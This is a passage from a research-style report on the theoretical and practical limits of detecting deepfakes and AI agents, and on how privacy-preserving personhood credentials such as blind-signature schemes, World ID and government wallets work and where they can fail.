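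How long a deepfake detector stays useful depends on which generators come after it. Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, built a detector with an AUC above 0.998, but its recall dropped by more than 30% on fakes made with techniques from six months later. *Revisiting Deepfake Detection* (2025) estimates that even the best of 618 training set-ups would produce a detector no better than chance after three rounds of new generators. However, *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) compared 21 generators from 2016 to 2024 and found that release date had no significant effect on the reliability of a detector's scores after allowing for how well the detector recognised each generator's output. A detector may cope well with a new generator that works like an old one, but it can fail immediately against an unfamiliar design.

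### A limit on every detector

Retraining can't help if the imitation leaves nothing to find. To measure how much is left, let *H*(*x*) be the probability that a human produces an observation *x*, such as a particular video or piece of text, and *M*(*x*) the probability that a machine does. The total variation distance between human and machine output is

TV = ½ × the sum of |*M*(*x*) − *H*(*x*)| over every possible *x*.

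Total variation distance (TV) is 0 if machines produce every observation as often as humans do, and 1 if no observation could come from both. It is also the largest possible gap between the share of machines a test flags and the share of humans it flags. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of humans, the share of machines it catches is therefore at most 0.01 + TV.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, apply this limit at every threshold and obtain a ceiling on the AUC of any detector:

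AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

The proof holds for any two sources, so it covers faces and pointer movements as well as text. A detector can catch 90% of machines while flagging 1% of people only if the total variation distance between human and machine output is at least 0.89, which means the two can hardly overlap.

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) explains that a better algorithm can't remove the limit on detection. If humans and machines were equally common, even a detector that used the exact probabilities of each output for both groups would be wrong in (1 − TV)/2 of cases, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. Better training can bring a real detector closer to this error rate, but not below it.

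The theorem doesn't establish how large TV is or whether it is shrinking. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that better models reduce it, and they offer two small experiments as evidence. One used artificial sequences of three symbols, and the other used four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with its vocabulary sorted into five groups. TV fell in both experiments as the models grew. Measuring TV for complete essays or videos is impractical because there are too many possible essays and videos to estimate each one's probability.

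*The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025) argues that imitators have the advantage because no detector can beat a generator that perfectly reproduces the distribution of real images. The argument holds for a perfect generator, but it doesn't show when actual generators will come close to that, and the paper accepts that detection remains feasible in some practical cases.

### What more observations can do

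*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) argues in response that the ceiling on detection looks low because it applies to a single observation. A social network can examine hundreds of posts from the same account. If human and machine output differ at all, the total variation distance (TV) between collections of independent observations approaches 1 exponentially as the collections grow. By the paper's formula, the number of observations needed rises with 1/TV², so halving the TV of a single observation means collecting about four times as many. In one of the paper's tests on GPT-2 text, a simple classifier's AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it used two passages from the same source instead of one.

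A worked example shows that the two results are compatible. It uses another measure of overlap, the Bhattacharyya coefficient (BC), which is the sum of √(*M*(*x*) × *H*(*x*)) over every possible observation. BC is 1 for identical sources and 0 for sources with nothing in common. It is convenient here because the BC of several independent events is the product of their separate BCs, and because it sets limits on TV:

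1 − BC ≤ TV ≤ √(1 − BC²).

Suppose the Bhattacharyya coefficient (BC) between human and AI agent behavior is 0.98 for one event, such as a single scroll or reply. The total variation distance (TV) is then at most √(1 − 0.98²) = 0.199, and the best possible AUC is at most 0.68. For 100 independent events like this, BC falls to 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.133, so TV is at least 1 − 0.133 = 0.867. The best detector's AUC is at least (1 + TV)/2, which is at least 0.93 here.

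| Independent events | BC | TV | AUC of the best possible detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 to 0.199 | 0.51 to 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.817 | 0.183 to 0.577 | 0.59 to 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.133 | 0.867 to 0.991 | 0.93 or more |
| 200 | 0.018 | 0.982 or more | 0.99 or more |

As machines imitate people better, a detector needs to observe more events to tell them apart. If the Bhattacharyya coefficient (BC) for one event rose to 0.998, the detector would need about 1,000 events to get the same guarantee that 100 gave before. Even the original 100 events don't quite guarantee the total variation distance (TV) of 0.89 needed to catch 90% of machines while flagging 1% of people.

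### A three-second selfie and a month-old account

A three-second selfie video at 30 frames per second contains 90 frames, but they are far from independent because they show the same face in the same light and, if the video is fake, come from the same software. If 100 events consist of ten groups of ten near-copies, the table's row for ten events applies, and the guaranteed AUC falls from 0.93 to 0.59. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent observations and show that the number of observations required grows with the strength of the dependence.

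A month of account use provides much more varied evidence, such as logins on different days, messages on different subjects and responses to unexpected events. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) reviews both results and notes that the original limit does not account for collecting several texts. But a bank has to decide whether to open an account before it can observe a month of behaviour, and a fraudster may need the account for only an afternoon. Waiting helps mainly where the service can restrict a new account in the meantime, for instance by capping transfers.

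The calculation also assumes that the detector knows how humans and machines behave. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that a developer can query an AI system to learn what it produces. Nobody can do the same for every kind of person, or for a tool known only to its maker. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which seven text detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native writers as AI-generated. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%.

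A longer record can make detection less accurate for people whose habits the detector mistakes for an AI agent's. Someone who always navigates by keyboard might produce 100 suspicious events in a month, and a detector that counts each one as independent evidence will wrongly rate that person as increasingly likely to be an AI agent.

The imitator may also change during the month. An account holder could use an agent only on some days, or a fraudster could switch models. Averaging over the month would then blur the difference, and the detector would have to work out from fewer observations when the change happened.

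A service that can't wait may be able to ask for better evidence. Schnell compares inspecting a finished text with questioning its author, where each question can depend on the last answer. A well-chosen question draws responses that humans and machines give with different probabilities, which increases the total variation distance (TV) between them. The Brno study used random gestures for the same reason. The benefit lasts only until imitators learn to respond to the new request as people do.

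### Traces that the content doesn't show

The limit applies to everything a detector records, including details that no human notices, so a fake can look perfect to people and still be detectable. In the DF26 study, volunteers labelled 25.2% of the clips from one version of the generator LTX 2.3 as fake, almost the same as the 24.0% of real clips they mislabelled. Three of the detectors still separated these fakes from real video with AUCs between 0.80 and 0.84.

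TwinD is designed to find such traces. Many recent generators first compose a video in a compressed numerical form, which a decoder then turns into pixels. The decoder leaves faint patterns in the video regardless of its content. To teach the detector these patterns, Yermakov and colleagues passed real video frames through a compressor and decoder, which left the visible content almost unchanged. They then put the original pixels back in random areas so the detector would also learn to find traces that cover only part of a picture.

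A detector trained on frames reconstructed by one decoder also detected output from others. Its AUC averaged 0.956 across 17 generators. None of the open-source generators used the decoder from training, and the makers of the closed ones don't disclose theirs. When the researchers left the reconstructed frames out of the training data, the AUC on fully synthetic faces fell by 18 points, so the traces that decoders leave in frames account for much of the detector's success.

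The traces are a by-product of the software, so an imitator can weaken them without making the content more lifelike. Noise and downscaling both reduced TwinD's accuracy, probably by hiding fine detail. The pointer signal that exposed Playwright agents is also a by-product. A service can itself destroy the traces by shrinking or compressing a selfie before analysing it.

Removing one trace of a fake can leave another. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested their company BitMind's detector on face swaps. Downscaling lowered its AUC from 0.936 to 0.799, but software that sharpens and restores faces raised it to 0.996, probably because the restoration left patterns of its own. An imitator therefore needs a treatment that hides the old traces without adding new ones.

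These traces could also become less useful if phones increasingly process ordinary selfies with neural networks, because honest users' pictures may then acquire similar patterns. Schnell describes human and machine writing as "two moving families", and the description would also fit genuine and fake selfies. The total variation distance (TV) between them would then shrink even if the fakes did not improve.

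### Who can adapt faster, and at what cost

At a live checkpoint, the service has usually chosen its detector before the attack, so an attacker can try several kinds of fake until one passes. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) describes a detection contest, NTIRE 2026, that combines 42 generators with 36 ways of altering their output. That allows up to 1,512 pairings, and an attacker needs only one that the detector misses.

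A service that keeps its recordings can use newer detectors to check for older fakes. A bank could run last year's selfies through this year's detector and find accounts it should never have opened. Any stolen money may be gone by then, and storing everyone's face creates a privacy risk, but rechecking could stop a fraudster from using the accounts that are still open.

Six of the seven generators in DF26 came out within five months, so a detector updated once a year will often be used on fakes from generators newer than its last update. BitMind tries to keep up by paying outsiders both to build detectors and to make fakes that defeat them, and it refreshes the test material about every four hours. Its customers still use a snapshot fixed at a particular date. On media from generators that were new to the oldest snapshot, later snapshots raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from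 0.864 to 0.936 for video. BitMind was testing its own product, but the results support frequent updating. Certification slows updates, since a laboratory may need weeks to retest each version.

Computing is cheap for both sides. One training run for TwinD takes about an hour on a single data-centre chip, and the finished detector combines three runs. The open-source generators in DF26 took three to 33 minutes of chip time per clip, which comes to between 15 cents and $1.65 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour.

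Finding and labelling new fakes is the defender's larger expense. Chandra and colleagues call this work costly and prone to human error, and their collection is too small for large-scale training. Retraining also takes more computation over time, because the standard method in *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) uses examples from every past generator at each update. Training only on the latest fakes would take less computation, but the detector might lose its ability to recognise old ones, which attackers can still use.

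A stolen identity may cost the attacker more than the fake. With the $12 identity packages that Persona found on sale, an attempt might cost about $15 in total. If a successful account were worth $300, fraud would be profitable whenever more than one attempt in 20 succeeded, so a detector that stopped 95% of attempts would only bring the attacker to break-even. The bank could also limit new accounts, a measure that doesn't go out of date when a new generator appears. If the limits reduced each account's value to a fraudster to $100, the attacker would need to succeed 15% of the time to break even.

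### What would count as failure

Detectors can recover after a new generator defeats them, as they did on DF26. A fair test would use fakes from generators released after the detector's last update, fix the share of genuine users the detector may reject, and count how many fakes it catches before the next update. BitMind's detector, for example, had an AUC of 0.822 on the Deepfake-Eval-2024 videos but caught only 24% of the fakes when set to wrongly flag 1% of real ones.

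If a bank had a detector that performed like this and 1% of its 1,000,000 applicants were attackers, the detector would flag 2,400 attackers and 9,900 genuine customers, so about one flag in five would be correct. At $5 per review, the bank would spend about $26 for each attacker it caught. But 7,600 attackers would pass. An applicant who passed would have about a one in 130 chance of being an attacker, only slightly lower than the one in 100 chance before the test. The flags would still be useful, but passing the test would not be a good enough reason to admit someone.

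Detection would fail completely at a checkpoint if TV stayed close to zero for everything the service could lawfully record in the time available, including responses to its own requests. Short, one-off observations such as selfies will probably reach that point before long-lived accounts do. Current video generators haven't reached that point, because TwinD can still separate most of their output from real footage. But a checkpoint could become unworkable much earlier if each detector update arrived only after attackers had made their money, or if catching enough attackers meant rejecting more genuine customers than the service could afford to check by other means.

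## How a personhood credential works

With a personhood credential, an issuer such as a government office or a company checks once, at enrolment, that the holder is a human, which replaces repeated detection. The hard part is preventing the issuer from learning which websites the holder visits, and preventing the websites from combining their records on the holder.

### From anonymous credentials to proof of personhood

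The underlying cryptography dates from the early 1980s, when the American cryptographer David Chaum worked out how a bank could sign a digital coin without seeing its serial number, so that it couldn't trace the coin once the owner had spent it. Chaum later proposed anonymous credentials, which would let a person use a different pseudonym with each organisation. The person could still show one organisation a statement signed by another, but the two organisations couldn't match their records.

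Chaum wanted to protect people from organisations that collect data. In 2002, John Douceur of Microsoft Research described a threat to organisations, the Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many by holding multiple accounts or identities. Douceur showed that a network with no central authority to vouch for identities can't rule this out under realistic conditions. Adler and colleagues give an example from 2017, when bots sent the US communications regulator nearly 18 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. Anonymity alone makes this problem worse, because a service that can't tell its users apart can't detect when one person holds two accounts.

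In 2008, Bryan Ford and Jacob Strauss suggested a low-tech remedy called a "pseudonym party". Everybody who wants a credential turns up at the same time and leaves with exactly one, since nobody can attend two parties at once. In 2017, Ford and other colleagues used the phrase "proof of personhood" for a similar scheme that would give each participant in a cryptocurrency an equal stake. The phrase now covers all schemes that establish that an account belongs to a distinct human.

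Adler and colleagues combined Chaum's privacy protections with Ford's one-per-person limit and presented the result as a defence against AI. They preferred the name "personhood credential" because many proof-of-personhood projects aim for a single worldwide register, often a biometric one, while a personhood credential can be local. For example, a state could offer one to everybody with a tax number.

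### The two requirements

Adler and colleagues require a personhood credential system to have credential limits and unlinkable pseudonymity.

Credential limits mean that an issuer gives each person at most one credential. The issuer has to check at enrolment whether the applicant already has one. It also has to make theft and transfer less useful, for instance by making credentials expire quickly. The limit applies to each issuer separately, so a person who enrols with three issuers can hold three credentials.

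Unlinkable pseudonymity means that the holder uses a different pseudonym at each service. The holder keeps the same pseudonym within a service, and nobody can link it to the holder's pseudonyms at other services, even if the issuer and the services pool their records. A service learns only that the visitor holds a valid credential and, if the visitor agrees, whether that credential is new to the service.

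The two requirements are in tension because the issuer has to recognise people when they enrol but be unable to recognise them later. It can meet both by keeping less information. For example, an issuer that relies on tax numbers can mark each number as used without recording which credential its owner received.

### The protocol, step by step

In a version that uses Chaum's signing method, the protocol has six steps:

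1. The holder's phone picks a long random number, *s*, and keeps it secret.
2. The phone disguises the secret and sends the disguised version to the issuer.
3. The issuer checks the person, signs the disguised version and notes that this person has now had a credential.
4. The phone removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the secret itself.
5. When a website asks for a credential, the phone calculates a pseudonym from *s* and the website's name. It then proves that the pseudonym comes from a secret the issuer has signed.
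6. The website checks the proof and looks up whether it already knows the pseudonym.

Signing something unseen sounds impossible, but the arithmetic is short. In the RSA signature system, the issuer publishes two numbers, *n* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, to itself. Its signature on a number *m* is the remainder when *m*ᵈ is divided by *n*. Anyone can check a signature by raising it to the power *e*, which gives back *m*. To disguise *m*, the phone multiplies it by *r*ᵉ, where *r* is random. The issuer's signature on the result is

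(*m* × *r*ᵉ)ᵈ = *m*ᵈ × *r*,

and dividing by *r* leaves *m*ᵈ, the signature the phone wanted.

In a small example, *n* = 33, *e* = 3, *d* = 7, the secret is 5 and the random *r* is 2. Real systems use an *n* of more than 600 digits.

- The phone calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 33, and sends the 7.
- The issuer calculates 7⁷ = 823,543, which leaves a remainder of 28, and returns the 28.
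- The phone divides 28 by 2 and gets 14.
- To check the signature, 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5, the original secret.

The issuer has seen 7 and 28, but not 5 or 14. More computing power wouldn't help it find the secret, because nearly every other possible secret would also have produced a 7 with some *r*.

The phone can't show websites the signature, 14, because two websites that received it could tell they had the same visitor. Instead, it gives them a zero-knowledge proof, which proves that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In a simple case, somebody wants to prove they know *x*, where *y* = *g*ˣ is public. All the arithmetic uses remainders so that nobody can work backwards from *y* to *x*. The person picks a random *k* and sends *t* = *g*ᵏ. The website replies with a random number *c*, and the person answers with *z* = *k* + *cx*. The website then checks that *g*ᶻ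 = *t* × *y*ᶜ.

A person who doesn't know *x* could choose a *t* that works for one guessed value of *c*, but that *t* would fail for the others. The answer doesn't reveal *x*, because the random *k* masks it. Credential systems prove a longer statement, which is that the phone holds a secret and the issuer's signature on that secret, and that it calculated the pseudonym correctly.

### One holder and two websites

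The formula for the pseudonym, in the notation of Buterin (2025), in *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?*, is

pseudonym = *H*(*s*, service name),

where *H* is a hash function. A hash function turns any input into a random-looking string of fixed length. It always gives the same output for the same input, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the output.

Suppose Lena has one credential and wants to join a forum and a ticket shop. The pseudonyms below are invented and much shorter than real ones:

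| What Lena does | What her phone calculates | Pseudonym | What the website does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins the forum | *H*(*s*, "forum") | 7c1e | Finds no match and opens an account |
| Joins the ticket shop | *H*(*s*, "tickets") | b940 | Finds no match and opens an account |
| Tries to open a second forum account | *H*(*s*, "forum") | 7c1e | Finds a match and refuses |

Lena can't get a new pseudonym by changing her email address or browser, because the formula uses neither. If she made one up, the proof would fail, and she can't switch to a new secret because the issuer has signed only one for her. If the forum bans 7c1e, she stays banned for as long as she has the same secret. An issuer that renews credentials every year therefore has to sign the old secret again, or every banned user could return once a year.

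A forum can allow three accounts per person by adding a number from 1 to 3 to the service name, which gives Lena three pseudonyms that nobody can link. WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol*, a description of the system behind World ID, recommends separate names like these over letting people reuse a pseudonym, because reuse links a person's actions. A service can also include the month in the name to give each person one token per month.

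The secret *s* has to be random so that a website can't guess it. If it were a nine-digit passport number, a computer could quickly calculate all one billion possible pseudonyms and find Lena's. The phone also has to show Lena which service a proof is for. Otherwise, a dishonest website could ask her for a proof meant for the forum and use it there in her place.

### What the issuer and the websites learn

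| Who | What they have | What they can't work out from it |
|---|---|---|
| The issuer | The names of people who enrolled and the disguised values it signed | Where anyone uses a credential |
| The forum | Lena's forum pseudonym and proof that the issuer enrolled her | Her name, or her pseudonym elsewhere |
| The forum and the ticket shop together | Two lists of pseudonyms | Which entries belong to the same person |
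| The issuer and the forum together | A list of people and a list of pseudonyms | Which pseudonym is Lena's |

The table covers only what the credential itself reveals. If Lena enrols at 2:02 p.m. and a new forum account appears at 2:03, the issuer and the forum can make a good guess that it is hers. If the issuer were a village library that had enrolled only 40 people, she would be one of just 40 possible owners. Adler and colleagues point out that websites can still recognise a visitor by their browser, so a website that runs the behavioural detectors described earlier could undo much of the credential's privacy.

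Lena's privacy depends on *s* staying secret. Anyone who obtains it can calculate *H*(*s*, "forum"), *H*(*s*, "tickets") and the equivalent for any other service they can name, then use the results to find her accounts on those services, including old ones.

### What different systems vouch for

Several existing systems use similar cryptography, but they certify different things:

| System | What a website can conclude | Limit per person |
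|---|---|---|
| Government wallet | A government issued this visitor a document with certain details | Usually one document per country |
| Privacy Pass | The visitor's device, account or earlier behaviour passed a check | None |
| World ID | The visitor's phone holds the secret of somebody who enrolled as a new person | One |

A government wallet is a phone app that holds official documents such as a driving licence. Many wallets offer selective disclosure, which lets the holder show one detail and withhold the rest. The government combines each detail with a different random number, hashes the result and signs the list of hashes. To prove she is over 18, Lena sends the website the signed list, the detail that she is over 18 and that detail's random number. The website hashes the detail and number together and checks that the result is on the list.

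Selective disclosure hides Lena's address, but two websites can still match her visits because the signed list is the same every time she shows it. Governments can prevent this by giving each phone a stack of copies of the list with different random numbers, each to be used once. But a government that kept a record of the copies could still identify her with a website's help, which Adler and colleagues' second requirement forbids.

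A zero-knowledge proof about the document closes this gap. IPTF, an Ethereum group that works on privacy, lists a service called ZKPassport that creates such proofs using the chips in passports from more than 120 countries. But the government that issued a passport knows everything on its chip, so it could work out a pseudonym calculated from that data alone. IPTF describes one remedy, in which 13 computers jointly contribute to the calculation so that the government can't link a pseudonym to a passport. People with two nationalities can still get two identities.

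Privacy Pass began as a way to spare people repeated CAPTCHAs. A visitor who has passed a check receives a batch of tokens, signed blind much like Lena's secret, and uses one at each website that requires it. Apple has used a version since 2022 in which it vouches for the visitor's device and account. The website can't connect one token with another, which protects the visitor's privacy, but the tokens don't show how many people are involved. Somebody with 100 approved phones can collect tokens on all of them, and an AI agent running on an approved phone can use the phone's tokens as easily as the owner can. Privacy Pass can therefore slow mass sign-ups, but it can't enforce one account per person.

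World ID comes closest to the definition of a personhood credential. World scans a person's iris to check whether they have enrolled before, then adds a hash of a secret held on their phone to a public list instead of using a blind signature. The phone can later prove that it holds the secret behind one of the entries without revealing which one, so the person is hidden among everyone on the list. IPTF counts more than 25 million registrations.

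The whole list is too large for a phone to download, so World hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single value remains. To prove that an entry is on a list of a billion, a phone needs only about 30 of these hashes. It normally fetches them from a server, which can then match the phone's network address to its entry on the list. WorldDAO acknowledges that this is a "minor breach of privacy". Users can avoid it by connecting through an anonymising network.

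### Whether AI could obtain or forge a credential

Adler and colleagues claim that AI can't pass as a person offline. This holds for an issuer that meets applicants face to face. But they also allow issuers to enrol people remotely with a passport, because its owner once had to appear in person to get it. The passport doesn't prove that the applicant is the person who collected it. An issuer that checks this with a selfie is relying on the kind of test that failed at ABN AMRO. Reading the passport's chip exposes a forged document, but not a stolen or borrowed one.

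Forging a credential's cryptography would require an efficient method for solving certain mathematical problems, and Adler and colleagues argued in 2024 that neither humans nor AI systems had one. AI has since become very good at looking for such methods. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme then under review as a US standard. The AI model found the attack in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000, after human experts had examined HAWK for two years. The attack cut the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its designers withdrew it, according to Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026).

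The same project improved attacks on Poseidon, the hash function in WorldDAO's description of World ID, by less than a factor of ten. That improvement is negligible if an attack needs something like 2¹²⁸ steps.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published an attack on two standards in use, the encryption standard ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA. Both are post-quantum, meaning they are designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack needs a quantum computer and far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations (Martin, 2026, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). A panel of cryptographers who saw the work in advance found no new attack for ordinary computers.

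Two days later, US agencies made a more worrying announcement with far less detail. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that AI companies had told the agencies of new findings that affect some of the cryptography people rely on today. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, and they didn't name the systems. On the same day, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of sensitive government systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, quotes the NSA's list of algorithms to look for, which includes most elliptic curves (a common basis for signatures) and pairing-based cryptography (a more specialised use of such curves).

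Experts disagree about what the NSA's list implies. The NSA still tolerates larger elliptic curves and long RSA keys for now, and Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes from this that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, replies that earlier NSA guidance already specified those larger sizes, so the same list could have appeared without any new attack. As of early December 2026, no published AI result lets anybody forge a signature in a widely used scheme. Unpublished results affect some cryptography in use, which may or may not include signature schemes.

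If Valsorda is right, personhood credentials are more exposed than most systems. Government wallets commonly rely on signatures that use a 256-bit curve called P-256, one of the curves he names. According to WorldDAO, World ID's proofs use a pairing-based method called Groth16. An attacker who could forge either a signature or a proof could pose as any number of people who don't exist.

The privacy of the system would make such forgeries hard to spot. A website can't ask the issuer about one suspicious credential, since the issuer can't tell the credentials apart. The website could be certain of forgery only if it counted more pseudonyms than the issuer had enrolled people. By contrast, when a face-swap detector gets worse, the resulting fraud cases can be linked to particular selfies.

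A break in the cryptography would do less damage to past privacy than to the limit on credentials. The disguise in a blind signature doesn't depend on a hard mathematical problem, so a later breakthrough can't remove it. Pseudonyms made with a sound hash function would also stay unlinkable if elliptic-curve cryptography were broken. But some credential systems use elliptic curves to calculate pseudonyms, and an attacker who broke those curves could link old accounts.

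Issuers can prepare by using proofs that depend only on hash functions, such as zk-STARKs, although these are much larger than Groth16 proofs. They can also require two signatures built on different mathematics, so that a forger has to break both. Either change would be much easier to make before an attack than during one, because issuers would have to update every credential and websites would have to update their checks.

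### Buterin's objection to one identity per person

In 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued that strict one-per-person identity could leave people with less privacy than they have now, even if the cryptography works perfectly.

Staying pseudonymous usually takes more than one account. Somebody might post under their own name in one and discuss an illness or criticise their government in another. Today an ordinary person can open about five Google accounts. If a social network allowed only one account per credential, somebody with a public and a private account would have to choose between them, even if a zero-knowledge proof hid their name from the network.

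The other half of the objection is that a government or an employer could force a person to reveal the secret *s* and use it to calculate every account they have. Buterin notes that the United States already requires some visa applicants to make their social media accounts public. A person can leave out an ordinary account and hope that nobody finds it, but they can't hide an account that can be calculated from the secret. A system can make this harder by having the phone and the service calculate each pseudonym together, so that nobody can reconstruct it without the service's help. The service then has to be available for every calculation, and a government may be able to compel it to help.

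Buterin proposes that *N* identities should cost an amount proportional to *N*². He reasons that a participant with ten times the resources of another can buy ten times the votes and also gains ten times as much from each, a hundredfold advantage. If one identity cost $1, two would cost $4 and five would cost $25, which many people could afford, but a thousand would cost $1 million. He doesn't think a flat price per account would solve the problem, because wealthy attackers would buy thousands. At $8 each, the monthly charge for a verified account on Twitter, a thousand would cost only $8,000.

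Whoever sets the price has to know how many identities a buyer already has. A one-per-person credential could in principle prove that number without linking the accounts. The holder would pay $1 for a first pseudonym, $3 for a second, $5 for a third and so on, so *N* pseudonyms would cost *N*² dollars in total. But anybody who obtained *s* could still list all the holder's pseudonyms, so this would solve the pricing problem but not the coercion problem.

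Buterin's practical alternative is "pluralistic identity", in which no single issuer dominates. People might prove their personhood through acquaintances who vouch for them, or websites might accept many kinds of identity, such as passports, biometric credentials and established online accounts. Most people have some of these, and each additional one is harder to get. Nobody can demand a complete set, because nobody knows how many a person has. Somebody whose eyes can't be scanned could use a passport, and a stateless person could use another accepted kind of identity.

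Adler and colleagues anticipated part of this a year earlier. They also reject a single issuer and want people to be able to hold several credentials, up to a limit. A website could also allow three unlinked accounts per credential, or admit accounts without a credential and label the verified ones. In that case Lena could keep her private account, though other users might filter it out.

The remaining disagreement is about whether a known limit is safe. Buterin argues that if everyone knows people can have five accounts, a coercer will demand all five. He also expects companies to choose what suits their business, usually one account per person. Adler and colleagues' proposal needs a limit because without one a website can't stop a banned user from returning indefinitely.

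In *ZK Won't Save Us*, McMullen, who co-founded an identity company and so has a commercial interest in the question, agrees with Buterin that identity has to stay plural. But plurality weakens security, because a website that accepts any one of five credentials is only as strict as the most careless issuer. If that issuer can be fooled 10,000 times, the website will admit 10,000 fake people. IPTF describes a partial remedy that Human Passport already uses to distribute grants. It combines several weak signals into a score, so that no single email account or acquaintance is enough. A real person with few online accounts may then score too low.

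Plurality could also disappear without anybody deciding to abolish it, because supporting one credential that nearly everybody has is cheaper for a website than supporting five. Buterin regards a credential with close to 100% of the market as the greatest danger. A law could require large websites to accept several issuers, but a regulator would then have to decide which issuers check people carefully enough.

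## Issuing one credential per person and keeping it with that person

A zero-knowledge proof shows a website that an issuer signed the visitor's secret, but not that the issuer enrolled a different person each time or that the person who enrolled still controls the phone. Those guarantees depend on the enrolment process and on whatever keeps the credential with its holder afterwards. Fifty credentials all produce valid proofs even if an issuer mistakenly gave them to one fraudster, or one buyer collected them from 50 willing sellers.

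### Four ways to enrol people

An issuer needs evidence that an applicant is a real person whom it hasn't enrolled before. It can get this evidence from four main sources:

| Evidence | Who can enrol | How a false or second credential gets through | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government documents | Most residents of countries with good records, but not stateless people | Forged, stolen or borrowed documents, or a second nationality | States |
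| Biometrics | Anyone who can reach a scanner and has a readable iris, face or finger | A fake that fools the scanner, or a search that misses an earlier enrolment | Whoever runs the scanners and the search |
| Vouching by acquaintances | People who know existing members | Members who vouch for people who don't exist | The best-connected members |
| In-person events | People who can attend at the set time | Organisers who hand out extra credentials | Local organisers |

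Checking government documents is the quickest option, because states have already enrolled most of their residents. Vouching requires no papers or equipment, but a few dishonest members can vouch for an invented person and then use that false identity to vouch for another. In-person events make it physically difficult for one person to obtain two credentials, but they exclude anyone who is ill, at work or far away that day.

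An issuer that enrols people remotely with a document and a selfie is also exposed to the weaknesses of liveness detection. If its test accepts 2% of attacks, a fraudster who tries 1,000 stolen identities gets 20 credentials. At the $15 per attempt assumed earlier, each credential costs $750. That is expensive for a single bank account, but a credential works at every website that accepts the issuer, so one mistake at enrolment can do more damage than one mistake at a bank.

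World, the iris-scanning company, built its own scanner, the Orb, to avoid this problem. The Orb is a sphere that photographs a person's face and irises with several kinds of camera and light. WorldDAO's *The Orb* argues that neither smartphones nor existing iris cameras are suitable where people have strong incentives to cheat and nobody supervises them. WorldDAO's *World ID* concludes that only iris biometrics can establish uniqueness worldwide. It accepts that no such device is perfectly secure and that criminals who compromised an Orb could in theory create World IDs for people who don't exist.

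### Searching for a duplicate among millions

Even a perfect scanner leaves the issuer with a difficult search. It has to compare each newcomer with everybody already enrolled, and every comparison is another opportunity for a false match. If *p* is the chance that the scans of two different people match, a newcomer compared with *N* people is wrongly refused with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which is close to 1 − *e*^(−*pN*).

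WorldDAO's *Biometrics* quotes a false match rate of 1.1 in 10 million for one eye, from work by iris recognition pioneer John Daugman. At that rate, a newcomer compared with 18 million irises, about one for each person World has enrolled, would get 1.98 false matches on average and have an 86% chance of being wrongly refused. To keep that chance to 1% with a billion people enrolled, the false match rate would have to be about 1 in 100 billion.

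World's solution is to treat two enrollments as the same person only if both eyes match. If false matches in the two eyes are independent, the false match rate for a pair is *p*², or about 1.2 in 100 trillion. Wrongful refusals then almost disappear, but enrolling twice becomes easier, because a search misses a returning person if either eye fails to match. If each eye fails independently with probability *q*, the probability of a miss is 1 − (1 − *q*)², or nearly 2*q* when *q* is small.

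WorldDAO gives error rates for three systems, which lead to these results:

| Error rates from | Newcomers refused (one eye, 18 million enrolled) | Newcomers refused (both eyes, 1 billion enrolled) | Repeat enrolments missed (both eyes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daugman | 86% | 0.001% | 0.03% |
| An algorithm from NEC | 16% | 0.00001% | 8.8% |
| World's early, cautious estimate | Nearly 100% | 0.1% | 1% |

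NEC's algorithm almost never refuses an honest newcomer, but it would give a second credential to about 88,000 of every million people who came back for one, compared with about 280 at Daugman's rates. As the database grows, wrongful refusals become more likely but missed duplicates don't, because only a match with the person's own earlier scan can reveal a duplicate.

The operator sets how similar two irises must be to count as a match. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more duplicates. In *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons*, Daugman compared 632,500 iris images from a border control programme in the Middle East with one another. With suitably strict thresholds, the false match rate was below 1 in 200 billion, low enough for a billion people even using only one eye each.

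According to WorldDAO, World's own algorithm performed about as well as Daugman's figures outside the laboratory, but this is the company's own measurement, from an older edition of its white paper. In an independent 2018 test, NIST searched a database of 160,000 people, less than a hundredth the size of World's. The most accurate algorithm missed one enrolled person in 150 when set to produce a false match in one search out of 1,000. The calculation for two eyes also assumes that their errors are independent, so anything that spoils both images at once, such as a poor capture, would make the real rates differ from those in the table.

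### Comparing irises without a central database

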